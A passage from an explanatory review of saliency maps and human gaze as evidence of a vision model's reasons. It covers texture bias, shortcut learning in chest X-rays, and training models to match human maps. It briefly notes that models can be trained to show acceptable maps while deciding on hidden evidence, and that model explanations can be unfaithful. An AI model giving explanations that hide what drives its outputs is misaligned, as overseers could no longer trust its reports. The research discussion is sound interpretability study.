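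Removing features can also distort all these tests. An X-ray with a grey square over the heart is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

### Maps that a model states

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model for a heatmap, as Zhang did with Qwen and Gemma. Wang and Vallejo (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses viewed 33 pictures of scenes such as streets and corridors for ten seconds each. GPT-4o received the same pictures and returned a list of weighted points, which the researchers blurred into a heatmap.

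GPT-4o's maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the students' combined gaze, an NSS of 0.99 and an AUC of 0.81. On MIT300, a centre map came close to those NSS and AUC scores. MIT300 has different pictures and more viewers, so the comparison doesn't show how much better GPT-4o did than a centre map would on the 33 scenes.

The score measures how well GPT-4o predicts human viewing habits, so even a perfect score would reveal little about the model's own reasons. The instructions were to act as an expert on visual saliency, predict where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing, and give 20 to 25 points with a mild centre bias. GPT-4o didn't have to judge whether a scene was dangerous, so there was no decision for the heatmap to explain.

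Asking a model which evidence it used would be more direct, but its reply would also need checking. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests such replies. It uses about 5,300 pairs of pictures that differ by one object, which an image editor removed from one picture in each pair. Eight vision-language models answered a question about each picture and explained their answers. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when removing it had a large effect on the probabilities of the possible answers.

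The models' explanations didn't reliably identify the objects that affected their answers. Some left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer considerably, while others mentioned one whose removal had made little difference. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched these effects more closely than reasoning they wrote beforehand. As a control, the researchers passed pictures through the editor without removing anything. This changed the answers less than removing an object did, so editing flaws can't account for the whole effect.

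Developers can deliberately train a model to produce acceptable saliency maps while it bases its decisions on evidence the maps don't show.

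## Can a model look in the right place for the wrong reason?

Even if a model map is faithful, meaning that its bright areas are the parts of the picture the output depended on, it holds only one number for each place. Each place has a shape, a texture, a colour and a brightness, and one number can't show which of these the model used. The fourth step of the certifying argument, that the same place means the same reason, does not account for this.

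### Two classifiers and one cat

Two classifiers can both recognise cats, one by their outline and the other by the texture of their fur. In an ordinary photograph, the outline and the fur are in the same place. A very fine saliency map might be bright along the cat's edge for the first classifier and inside it for the second, but many maps are too coarse to show this difference. A cat 300 pixels wide spans only about four 73-pixel Grad-CAM cells, so most of the cells that cover it contain both outline and fur.

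Let *s*(*p*) and *t*(*p*) be the evidence for "cat" that the outline and the texture provide at place *p*, at the resolution of the map. A simple classifier weights the two by *a* and *b* and adds everything up:

$$M(p)=a\,s(p)+b\,t(p),\qquad S=\sum_p M(p)$$

The map *M* is faithful because the classifier computes its score *S* just by adding up these values. If *s* and *t* are equal everywhere, the outline classifier (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and the texture classifier (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) have identical maps, so every agreement formula gives them the same score against gaze. Replacing the cat's skin with an elephant's, without changing its outline, reduces the texture evidence *t* to zero. The outline classifier's score for "cat" therefore stays the same, while the texture classifier's score falls to zero. This swap is an intervention test, which changes part of the input and checks whether the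 output changes as it should.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures of this kind with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. People and four networks sorted them into 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. The retrained network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original, so a developer could have told the two apart without any swap.

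A later pair of networks is closer to the imagined pair. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, roughly as human eyesight does between birth and age 25. One version classified 65.0% of ordinary pictures correctly and chose the shape in 70% of conflicts. The same network with ordinary training had almost the same accuracy, 63.0%, but chose the shape in only 34% of conflicts.

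When Lu and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps on repainted pictures, the maps of the developmentally trained network followed the object, while those of the ordinary network favoured small patches or the background. But style transfer paints the new texture over the background as well as the object, so texture can draw the map away from the object. In a photograph of a real cat, the fur is only on the cat, so a map that highlights the cat could reflect either its fur or its shape.

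### Shape and texture in current models

Researchers disagree about how strongly networks prefer texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the repainted textures also carry colours and bits of outline. The textures fill the background too, so more of the picture favours the texture than the shape. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

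Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. They tested 20 people and three networks, and the table shows how much of its original accuracy each group or network kept.

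| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On this evidence, the older network depended mostly on the shapes of small parts, and training with captions produced a pattern of cue use much like that of humans. The method doesn't isolate each cue perfectly, because smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling adds artificial edges.

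Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the repainted pictures are also hard to recognise. When standard networks could answer with any of their classes, they named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%. On a cleaner set of 6,000 pictures that Kim and colleagues built, an ordinary ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between shape and texture, while two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape. More accurate models tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

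Other recent work still finds a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this preference in standard vision networks and a marked shift towards shape when language guides training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) contrasts traditional convolutional networks, which lean towards texture, with generative models, which lean towards shape. Both papers rely on conflict pictures, so some objections to the original set probably apply to them too.

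Current models therefore seem to use a mixture of cues, with both *a* and *b* above zero, and the map doesn't show the proportions. The mixture also depends on the training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the datasets, though not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. A map centred on a mole could come from a model that relies on the mole's colour or from one that relies on its border.

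### Reading a property off a map

According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for bird classifiers usually mark the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different species look almost the same. They don't show whether the classifier based its answer on colour, the shape of a body part or the position of the parts.

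Some methods try to measure how much a named property contributes to a model's output. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a photograph of an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian. The property "spotted" supplied more than half of the network's score for "dalmatian". A plain heatmap over the animal would have looked reasonable, because the animal was the right place to find evidence.

People are not good at filling this gap themselves. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or its caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A review of such experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), concludes that maps can help people understand a model's errors when the cause is in a particular part of the image,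 but are of little use when its location doesn't reveal what it is. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that maps can even mislead people by priming them to neglect important features that aren't highlighted.

### Other wrong reasons in the right place

A confounder can lie inside the relevant region. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training X-rays, half show enlarged hearts, and pacemaker leads cross the heart in 450 of the enlarged cases and 50 of the normal ones. A classifier that answers "enlarged" when a lead is present and "normal" otherwise is right 900 times out of 1,000. At a hospital where leads are equally common in both groups, its accuracy falls to 50%. Its saliency map covers the heart region at both hospitals because the leads are there. To expose the problem, a test has to remove the lead and leave the heart visible, since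 greying out the whole heart would also hide the lead, and the score would fall just as it would if the classifier relied on the heart.

Other confounders affect the whole image. A hospital's equipment and settings, for example, can change the contrast of an entire X-ray, including the part that shows the heart. A classifier could then identify the hospital from the heart region alone and use that to predict the diagnosis.

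A model can also use the right parts but ignore how they fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated anagrams, sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model solves an anagram only if it names both objects. With nine categories, guessing succeeds one time in 81. Two transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.3% and 75.0%), but the first, trained on labels, solved 23.6% of the anagrams, while the second, SigLIP, trained with language, solved 77.8%.

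Training on repainted pictures made networks classify by shape rather than texture far more often but hardly changed their anagram scores. DINOv2's score depended on communication between distant patches. It fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in the middle layers attend only to its close neighbours, but changed little when they blocked the neighbours and kept the distant patches. Similarly, a classifier that judged heart enlargement by measuring only the heart, and not the chest around it, would highlight the correct organ but could label normal hearts in large people as enlarged.

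### The X-ray experiments

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to stop relying on a shortcut (a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on the task). They expected this training to also move the classifiers' saliency maps to the relevant region, as it should if well-placed maps go with good reasons, but they did not find this shift.

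They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask, a region marked in advance as relevant. The simplest, Masked, scrambles the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff feeds the network both the full image *x* and the scrambled version, and penalises differences between their internal features *o*:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

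Here $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary training error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Adversarial method pursues the same goal with a second network, which tries to tell from the features whether the image was scrambled, while the classifier learns to fool it. GradMask works on the map itself, by penalising input gradients outside the mask:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{\partial\lvert\hat y_0-\hat y_1\rvert}{\partial x}\,(1-m)\right\rVert_2$$

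The outputs for the two classes are *ŷ*<sub>0</sub> and *ŷ*<sub>1</sub>, and *m* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The fifth method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises a slightly different gradient.

In the first, artificial task, the network had to classify pictures as containing one cross or two. In the 500 training pictures, a small box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test pictures reversed this rule. Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The ordinary network scored 0 because it had learned to use only the box. All five methods reduced this dependence, though GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best performance. Training runs with better-placed maps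 tended to have better test results, but the Masked networks solved the task even though their maps still marked the box.

The second task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and the test set reversed the proportions. The mask was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had identified the source of an X-ray from areas such as the shoulder.

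In the third task, the network had to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. One view supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other supplied 90% in the test. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

To score a map, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area shared by those pixels and the mask by the total area they covered. Because the two areas are the same size, an overlap of *J* means that the kept pixels cover a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the mask. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with maps from integrated gradients. The last row comes from separate training and test sets in which the shortcut didn't predict the disease.

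| Training | AUC, hearts | Overlap, hearts | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

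For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so the map went from covering roughly 10% of the marked area to 4%. Among the networks trained with the shortcut, GradMask tied with Masked for the best overlap, at 0.08, and was clearly best when the maps came from plain input gradients, at 0.17. But its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Someone choosing between ActDiff and GradMask by their maps would therefore have picked GradMask, the less accurate classifier by AUC.

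ActDiff's maps, averaged over many patients, seemed to shift from the abdomen and shoulders towards the lungs, even though their overlap with the marked areas in individual images had fallen.

The heart task comes closer to an example of the right place for the wrong reason. ActDiff's maps lay further inside the circle than those of the network trained without the shortcut, but its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.93 for the other network. The circle defines the right place very loosely, though, so a map inside it may not be on the heart.

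Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. Their average X-rays support this for pneumonia. The two views differ across the lungs, shoulders and torso, so a network confined to the lungs could still tell them apart. The experiment can't fully separate this explanation from the possibility that the saliency maps misrepresent what the network uses, but maps made by covering parts of the image gave a similar result, with ActDiff's overlap falling from 0.08 to 0.04.

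The paper lists several limits. Its experiments used small medical datasets with large, artificial shifts between training and test, so the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. None of the methods is guaranteed to remove a confounder inside the mask. Some results varied widely between training runs. The methods could also hurt performance. For example, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia data when there was no shortcut.

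ActDiff's success also depended on how the researchers tuned it. They chose λ with validation images in which the link between view and disease was already reversed. In a follow-up, the validation images had the same link as the training images, so the researchers couldn't tune λ and fixed it at 1. ActDiff then scored 0.33 on the reversed test, slightly below the 0.37 from ordinary training. A developer without images from a different setting might therefore not get the improvement.

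### Giving people and a network the same regions

If a person and a model that rely on the same region did so for the same reason, a region that is enough for a person to categorize a scene should generally be enough for a model. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, using the 60 photographs from the earlier study of scene categories by Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues. They blacked out everything except the most important 5% of each picture. The human regions came from the earlier study's deliberate-gaze and outlining tasks. The model regions came from applying two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, to a ResNet-152. XRAI adds up integrated gradients within connected segments of the picture.

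Twenty-four people saw a label, such as "lighthouse", and then decided whether the visible region matched it. False labels always named the most similar category, such as "windmill". The network classified the same regions without a label, and its answer counts as correct in the table if the right category was among its top five guesses out of 365 categories.

| Region | People's errors, objects | Network correct, objects | People's errors, landscapes | Network correct, landscapes |
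|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deliberate gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawn outline | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |

For photographs of lighthouses and windmills, people and the network both did better with the regions chosen by the attribution method XRAI than with those chosen by Grad-CAM, which tends to miss the top of such buildings. For deserts and wheat fields, both did better with Grad-CAM. There were only 20 photographs of each type, however, and the network's advantage with Grad-CAM for landscapes was three pictures.

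People recognised objects about equally well from both kinds of human region, gaze and outlines, but the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the outlines and only seven from the gaze regions. The two kinds of region overlapped considerably. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network did poorly on the gaze regions because of their shape, which was often a set of scattered blobs with sharp edges. People can ignore such edges, but the network had never seen pictures like these in training. If so, the result reflects the network's sensitivity to masking more than its usual reasons. Another weakness of the comparison is that the network classified regions chosen to explain its own decisions, whereas the people classified regions chosen by others.

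For offices and dining rooms, the network got none of the 5% regions right, including those its own maps ranked highest. People made errors on only 6% to 16% of these regions. The network's accuracy reached 90% when the XRAI regions grew to more than 30% of the picture, so it evidently needed to see much more of the room than the brightest part of its map.

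## Does training a model to match people change its reasons?

A developer who dislikes a classifier's saliency maps can train the network to produce maps like a person's as well as give correct answers. If agreement with human maps were a sign of good reasons, this training should produce them.

### How the penalty works

Most methods of this kind add a penalty to the ordinary training error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(M,H)$$

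*M* is the model map for a training picture, *H* is the human map, *D* is the distance between them, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Each training step calculates how every parameter affects both terms of the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the total. The model map therefore has to come from a method that allows this calculation, such as the input gradient, Grad-CAM or attention weights. The finished model uses only the picture, so human maps are needed only during training. Training this way with recorded gaze is a form of gaze supervision, but click maps or hand-drawn outlines can replace the gaze data.

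A network can lower the penalty by giving up evidence that lies outside the human map. It can also keep that evidence and change only the map. Suppose one hospital puts a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and *c* is 1 when the marker is there and 0 when it isn't. A classifier whose output is simply *c* has a gradient of 1 at the marker, and the penalty counts this against it. Training could replace that output with a steep step:

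$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(c-0.5)}}$$

With the marker present, the gradient is now about 0.0009, so the penalty is almost zero, but removing the marker still takes the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Penalties on attention weights have a different weakness, because information from the corner can reach the output through parts of the network that the penalty doesn't cover. The map can improve whether or not the model still relies on the marker, so researchers have to test the model's behaviour as well.

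### The harmonizer

The 2022 survey by Fel and colleagues, in which the more accurate networks tended to match people less, came with a proposed remedy called the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(h))^+\right\rVert_2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here *g* is the network's input gradient and *h* is the ClickMe map of the parts people think matter. *P<sub>i</sub>* blurs and shrinks a map to one of *N* sizes, so the loss compares both the broad layout and the detail. The function *z* rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because gradients and clicks have different units. The plus sign sets below-average values to zero, which limits the comparison to places that matter more than average to the network or to people. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's parameters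 θ small.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet and applied the penalty to the pictures that had a ClickMe map. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling (a rank correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but very little accuracy.

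The penalty directly rewards agreement, so a rise in agreement is expected. The experiment with partly hidden pictures is more informative because it doesn't use the model's saliency maps. As more of the important parts became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although it was not trained to do this. The network's behaviour had changed, and it apparently relied more on the parts that people choose.

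The trained model's human-like curve doesn't show that it used those parts of the image as people do, because the patch-based BagNet33 had a human-like curve too. Fel and colleagues suggest that training a model to match people might correct biases it picks up from its data, but they didn't plant a shortcut to test this.

### Changing only the attention

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, changed much less of the network. The starting point was ViT-B/16, a Google transformer already trained to classify photographs. Knights retrained only its self-attention, the part that controls how image patches exchange information, and froze the other two thirds of the parameters. The human maps came from 10,000 SALICON pictures, so they record mouse movements instead of gaze. The loss had two terms with equal weight:

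$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}+\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the squared difference between the retrained network's final summary of the picture and the original network's. The second is the KL divergence between the retrained network's attention rollout map and the human map. Neither term directly rewards correct answers.

A control network had the same training, except that each picture came with the human map of a different picture. It could therefore learn general habits such as centre bias, but not what draws people's attention in a particular scene.

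On 5,000 new pictures, the retrained network matched people better than the original and the control did on all five scores: linear correlation, NSS, AUC, KL divergence and a measure of overlap. Its accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in unusual positions and settings. For each of these three image sets, the results were at least 89 times as likely under the assumption that the two networks were equally accurate as under the assumption that their accuracy differed.

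Knights also measured three human viewing habits. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention density, or attention per unit of area. The third gives the spread of the map, where a lower number means more concentrated attention.

| Habit | People | Original | Retrained | Shuffled control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People and animals minus inanimate objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
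| Small objects minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Spread (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.38 | 15.41 |

The changes are mostly small. Retraining closed about a seventh of the gap between the network and humans in their preference for people and animals, and the shuffled maps alone produced half of that change. It closed about a tenth of the gap in spread. Measured as the share of the picture that an even spread with the same entropy would cover, spread was 87% for the original network, 85% for the retrained one and 65% for humans.

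Knights considers the objection that the network may only have learned to imitate human maps, and replies that the loss had no term for small objects and that imitation can hardly explain a reversed preference. But human maps are denser on small objects, so any network that fits them better should shift toward small objects too. The preference reversed because the value rose from −0.007 to 0.009, but crossing zero doesn't make this a different kind of change.

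The equal accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because the training was designed to preserve it. The classification layer, which Knights froze, takes only the network's final summary as input, and the loss kept that summary close to the original. If the original and retrained networks produced identical summaries for every picture, including edited ones, they would give identical answers. No intervention test could then distinguish them, and by that standard the retrained network would have kept its old reasons even though its saliency map had changed.

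The summaries probably changed somewhat, but accuracy doesn't show how. Two networks that are each right on 80% of the pictures can disagree on as many as 40% of them, if they never get the same picture wrong.

Knights concludes that where a transformer attends can change independently of what it has learned about objects. If the two are this easy to separate, an attention map is weak evidence about how the network uses what it has learned about objects.

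ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 0.39 to 0.11 in linear correlation with people and from 80.3% to 68.7% in ImageNet accuracy. Knights attributes both drops to the network's lack of a separate attention mechanism. However, the experiment also used a different kind of map (Grad-CAM), a much weaker penalty and a different part of the network. Since the harmonizer improved a ResNet-50 on both measures, the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

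### Training on planted shortcuts

Knights didn't plant a shortcut, so the experiment couldn't show whether the training removes a wrong reason. Dembinsky and colleagues built a set of small pictures for this purpose. Each shows a clothing item pasted at a random place onto a photograph of an animal or vehicle, and the network has to name one of ten types of item. They planted three shortcuts in separate versions of the set:

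- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a type of background that tends to go with the type of item
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

In the strongest versions, the shortcut matched the item in 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In the main test, it matched in 10% of pictures, the rate expected by chance with ten types of item. An ordinary network did worse on this test when the shortcut had been more reliable in training, so the network had learned to use the shortcut.

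Dembinsky and colleagues compared four additions to the training, two that alter the pictures and two that penalise the input gradient. The human map was the exact silhouette of the item, which is a cleaner target than gaze.

| Addition | What the network has to do | Accuracy when the shortcut fails | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the item when it appears alone on a plain background | Clearest gains | Modest improvement |
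| Uncertainty | Favour no answer when a disc covers the item | Rarely better | No consistent improvement |
| Invariance | Keep gradients low outside the item | Small, uneven gains | Clear improvement |
| Alignment | Match its gradient map to the silhouette | Small, uneven gains | Clear improvement |

The two map penalties raised the share of the map that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on the test with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the item alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A developer who judged the methods by their maps would have chosen the less effective kind, much as Viviano and colleagues found with X-rays.

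Even these gains may be larger than a developer would get in practice. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength λ that gave the best accuracy on the test with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build that test to choose λ.

To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also showed them pictures containing only the item or only the shortcut. The difference in accuracy measures the preference for the right evidence:

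$$\Phi=A_{\text{item}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that is right 60% of the time from the item alone and 90% of the time from the shortcut alone has a Φ of −30 points. Training on the item alone raised Φ most reliably when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. Isolating the item removes both. The colour cast also covers the item, so isolating the item leaves that shortcut in place, and the gains were smaller and less consistent.

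Likewise, training on only the heart region of a chest X-ray, or penalizing gradients outside it, would not stop a model from relying on a pacemaker lead that crosses the heart. A developer would need training images with the lead edited out, or enough images of normal hearts with leads.

The effect of the map penalties also depended on which map the researchers checked afterwards. The penalty applied to plain input gradients, and the improvement carried over best to closely related methods such as integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion maps and for two other methods that change the picture and observe the output. One would expect this pattern if the penalty changed the gradients more than it changed the network's behaviour.

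### More plausible and less faithful

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps remained faithful. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with a neutral value, a few at a time, and recorded at each step whether the network kept its original answer. Then they did the same starting with the lowest-ranked pixels. Their score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

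*M<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model's answer is still unchanged at step *i* when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the same for the lowest-ranked. A faithful map scores high because removing its highest-ranked pixels changes the answer much sooner than removing its lowest-ranked ones. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* falls from 1 at the first of the *n* steps to almost 0 at the last, so the early steps count most.

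When the background was the shortcut and matched 95% of the time, training on the item alone improved accuracy and Φ but lowered the faithfulness score for all six kinds of map. Training can therefore improve a network's behaviour while making its maps harder to trust.

Combining all four additions gave a more worrying result for the corner square at 95%. Accuracy on the random-shortcut test rose, the network relied more on the item and less on the square, and the maps shifted towards the item. These changes would look like success to a developer, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the maps more than the behaviour, so the new maps understated how much the network still depended on the square. The ordinary network's maps could be very faithful because they marked the square.

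Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. Agreement between model saliency and human gaze may be some evidence about the reasons of a network that never trained on human maps, but it is weaker evidence about a network that did, because the training rewards agreement whether or not the reasons improve.

These pictures were small and artificial, so the balance could differ with natural shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which map penalties did help, using target maps based on the physics of cracks in a material instead of human judgement. They don't reject such penalties altogether, but advise developers to say whether they are trying to improve behaviour, plausibility or faithfulness, and to measure that directly.

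### Teaching a model to reason from gaze

Gaze can also guide training without a penalty on any internal map. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to write out their reasoning and attach image coordinates to the steps. For example, a step might state that a curve peaks in 2015 and give the position of the peak.

Researchers recorded the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials in which they answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded scenes. A large vision-language model then generated worked examples from the picture, the question and the list of fixations, without being given the correct answer. The researchers removed examples with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions and used the rest to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A second stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct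 answers and a valid format, and used no gaze data.

The main question was how strictly the worked examples should follow the fixations. The table gives accuracy on six benchmarks and agreement with people's gaze on new trials. Agreement is the information gain over a uniform map, in bits per fixation.

| Worked examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Agreement |
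|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw fixations with the person's spoken thoughts | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| A selection of the fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as a flexible guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |

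When human fixations served as a flexible guide, the writer of the training examples could skip some and add places where nobody had looked. Models fine-tuned on examples that copied every fixation agreed more with human gaze than models trained with the flexible guide (1.04 against 0.84 bits), but were much less accurate (55.9% against 65.3%). They often returned to the same places and produced confused, repetitive output. Human fixations include second looks and dead ends, some of which come from limits of memory and eyesight that a model doesn't share.

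The version with fixations from other trials kept the format of the examples but changed their content. Its accuracy was 55.8%, against 55.9% with the right fixations, while agreement fell almost to zero. In this format, the content of the gaze determined where the model placed its points but made almost no difference to its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning changed the ranking, giving flexible guidance the highest agreement, at 1.15 bits. Flexible guidance was still more accurate than copying every fixation, but the model trained without gaze caught up in accuracy, at 68.8%, and its agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. Rewarding correct answers was enough to move its points towards places where people look, presumably because many of those places are useful. All the models remained well below the human reference of 1.97 bits.

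### Better grounded claims

Flexible guidance gave the model a lasting benefit that didn't appear in its accuracy. For 1,500 questions, Sarch and colleagues sampled one point from each answer, along with the claim attached to it. The point was on or near the subject of the claim in 84.1% of answers from the gaze-guided model and 79.8% of answers from the model trained without gaze. In 74.9% and 70.5% of answers, respectively, the point was well placed and the picture also supported the claim. Both models were tested after reinforcement learning, so the advantage survived a long stage of training without gaze.

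Another AI model made these judgements. Two people rated 100 of the outputs without knowing which model had produced them, and each agreed with the AI's judgements about the placement of the point 90% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most points were well placed, but the AI's errors would have to favour one model to create the difference.

The written reasoning also changed. Compared with the original Qwen model, the gaze-guided model divided the task into steps more often, by 18.7 percentage points, while the model trained without gaze did so slightly less often. The model trained without gaze checked its earlier results more, by 25.7 points, while the gaze-guided model checked them less, by 6.6 points.

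Better placed points make it easier for readers of the model's reasoning to check a claim against the picture. They are weaker evidence about what produced the answer, because the agreement score covers only the coordinates the model writes down, and the two models were equally accurate despite the difference in grounding. An intervention test could measure whether the answer changes when the place a step cites is covered or altered. If it changed more often for the gaze-guided model, that would be evidence that gaze had affected its reasons as well as its description of them.

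### Gaze in first-person video

Some of the largest reported gains come from video filmed with head-mounted cameras. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained five vision-language models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. They added an attention layer and penalised the KL divergence between its weights and the wearer's recorded gaze. To reduce noise, they combined the gaze from the last 200 milliseconds and dropped earlier points if the view had changed too much.

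The scores measure how closely the model's description matches a reference text in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. Gaze training raised them by 0.089 to 0.105 for future actions and by 0.049 to 0.069 for current ones. Most of the gain remained on a second dataset of cooking videos, without further training.

The added layers explain only a small part of the improvement. For one model, OpenFlamingo, extra attention layers without gaze raised the score for future actions from 0.653 to 0.670, while gaze training raised it to 0.751. The share of the ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%.

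Gaze-trained models also seemed less likely to describe objects or actions that weren't in the video. An evaluator who didn't know which model had written each description found such errors in 28 of 200 descriptions from gaze-trained models, compared with 41 of 200 from the ordinary model. If the two sets of descriptions are treated as independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is promising but not firm.

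People tend to look at an object just before they pick it up, so in this task the wearer's gaze partly reveals the answer the model is learning to produce. In a rough check by Pani and Yang, 74% of the reference descriptions precisely matched the objects or actions in the area where the wearer was looking. A radiologist's gaze on the heart reveals the diagnosis much less directly.

### Gaze for robots

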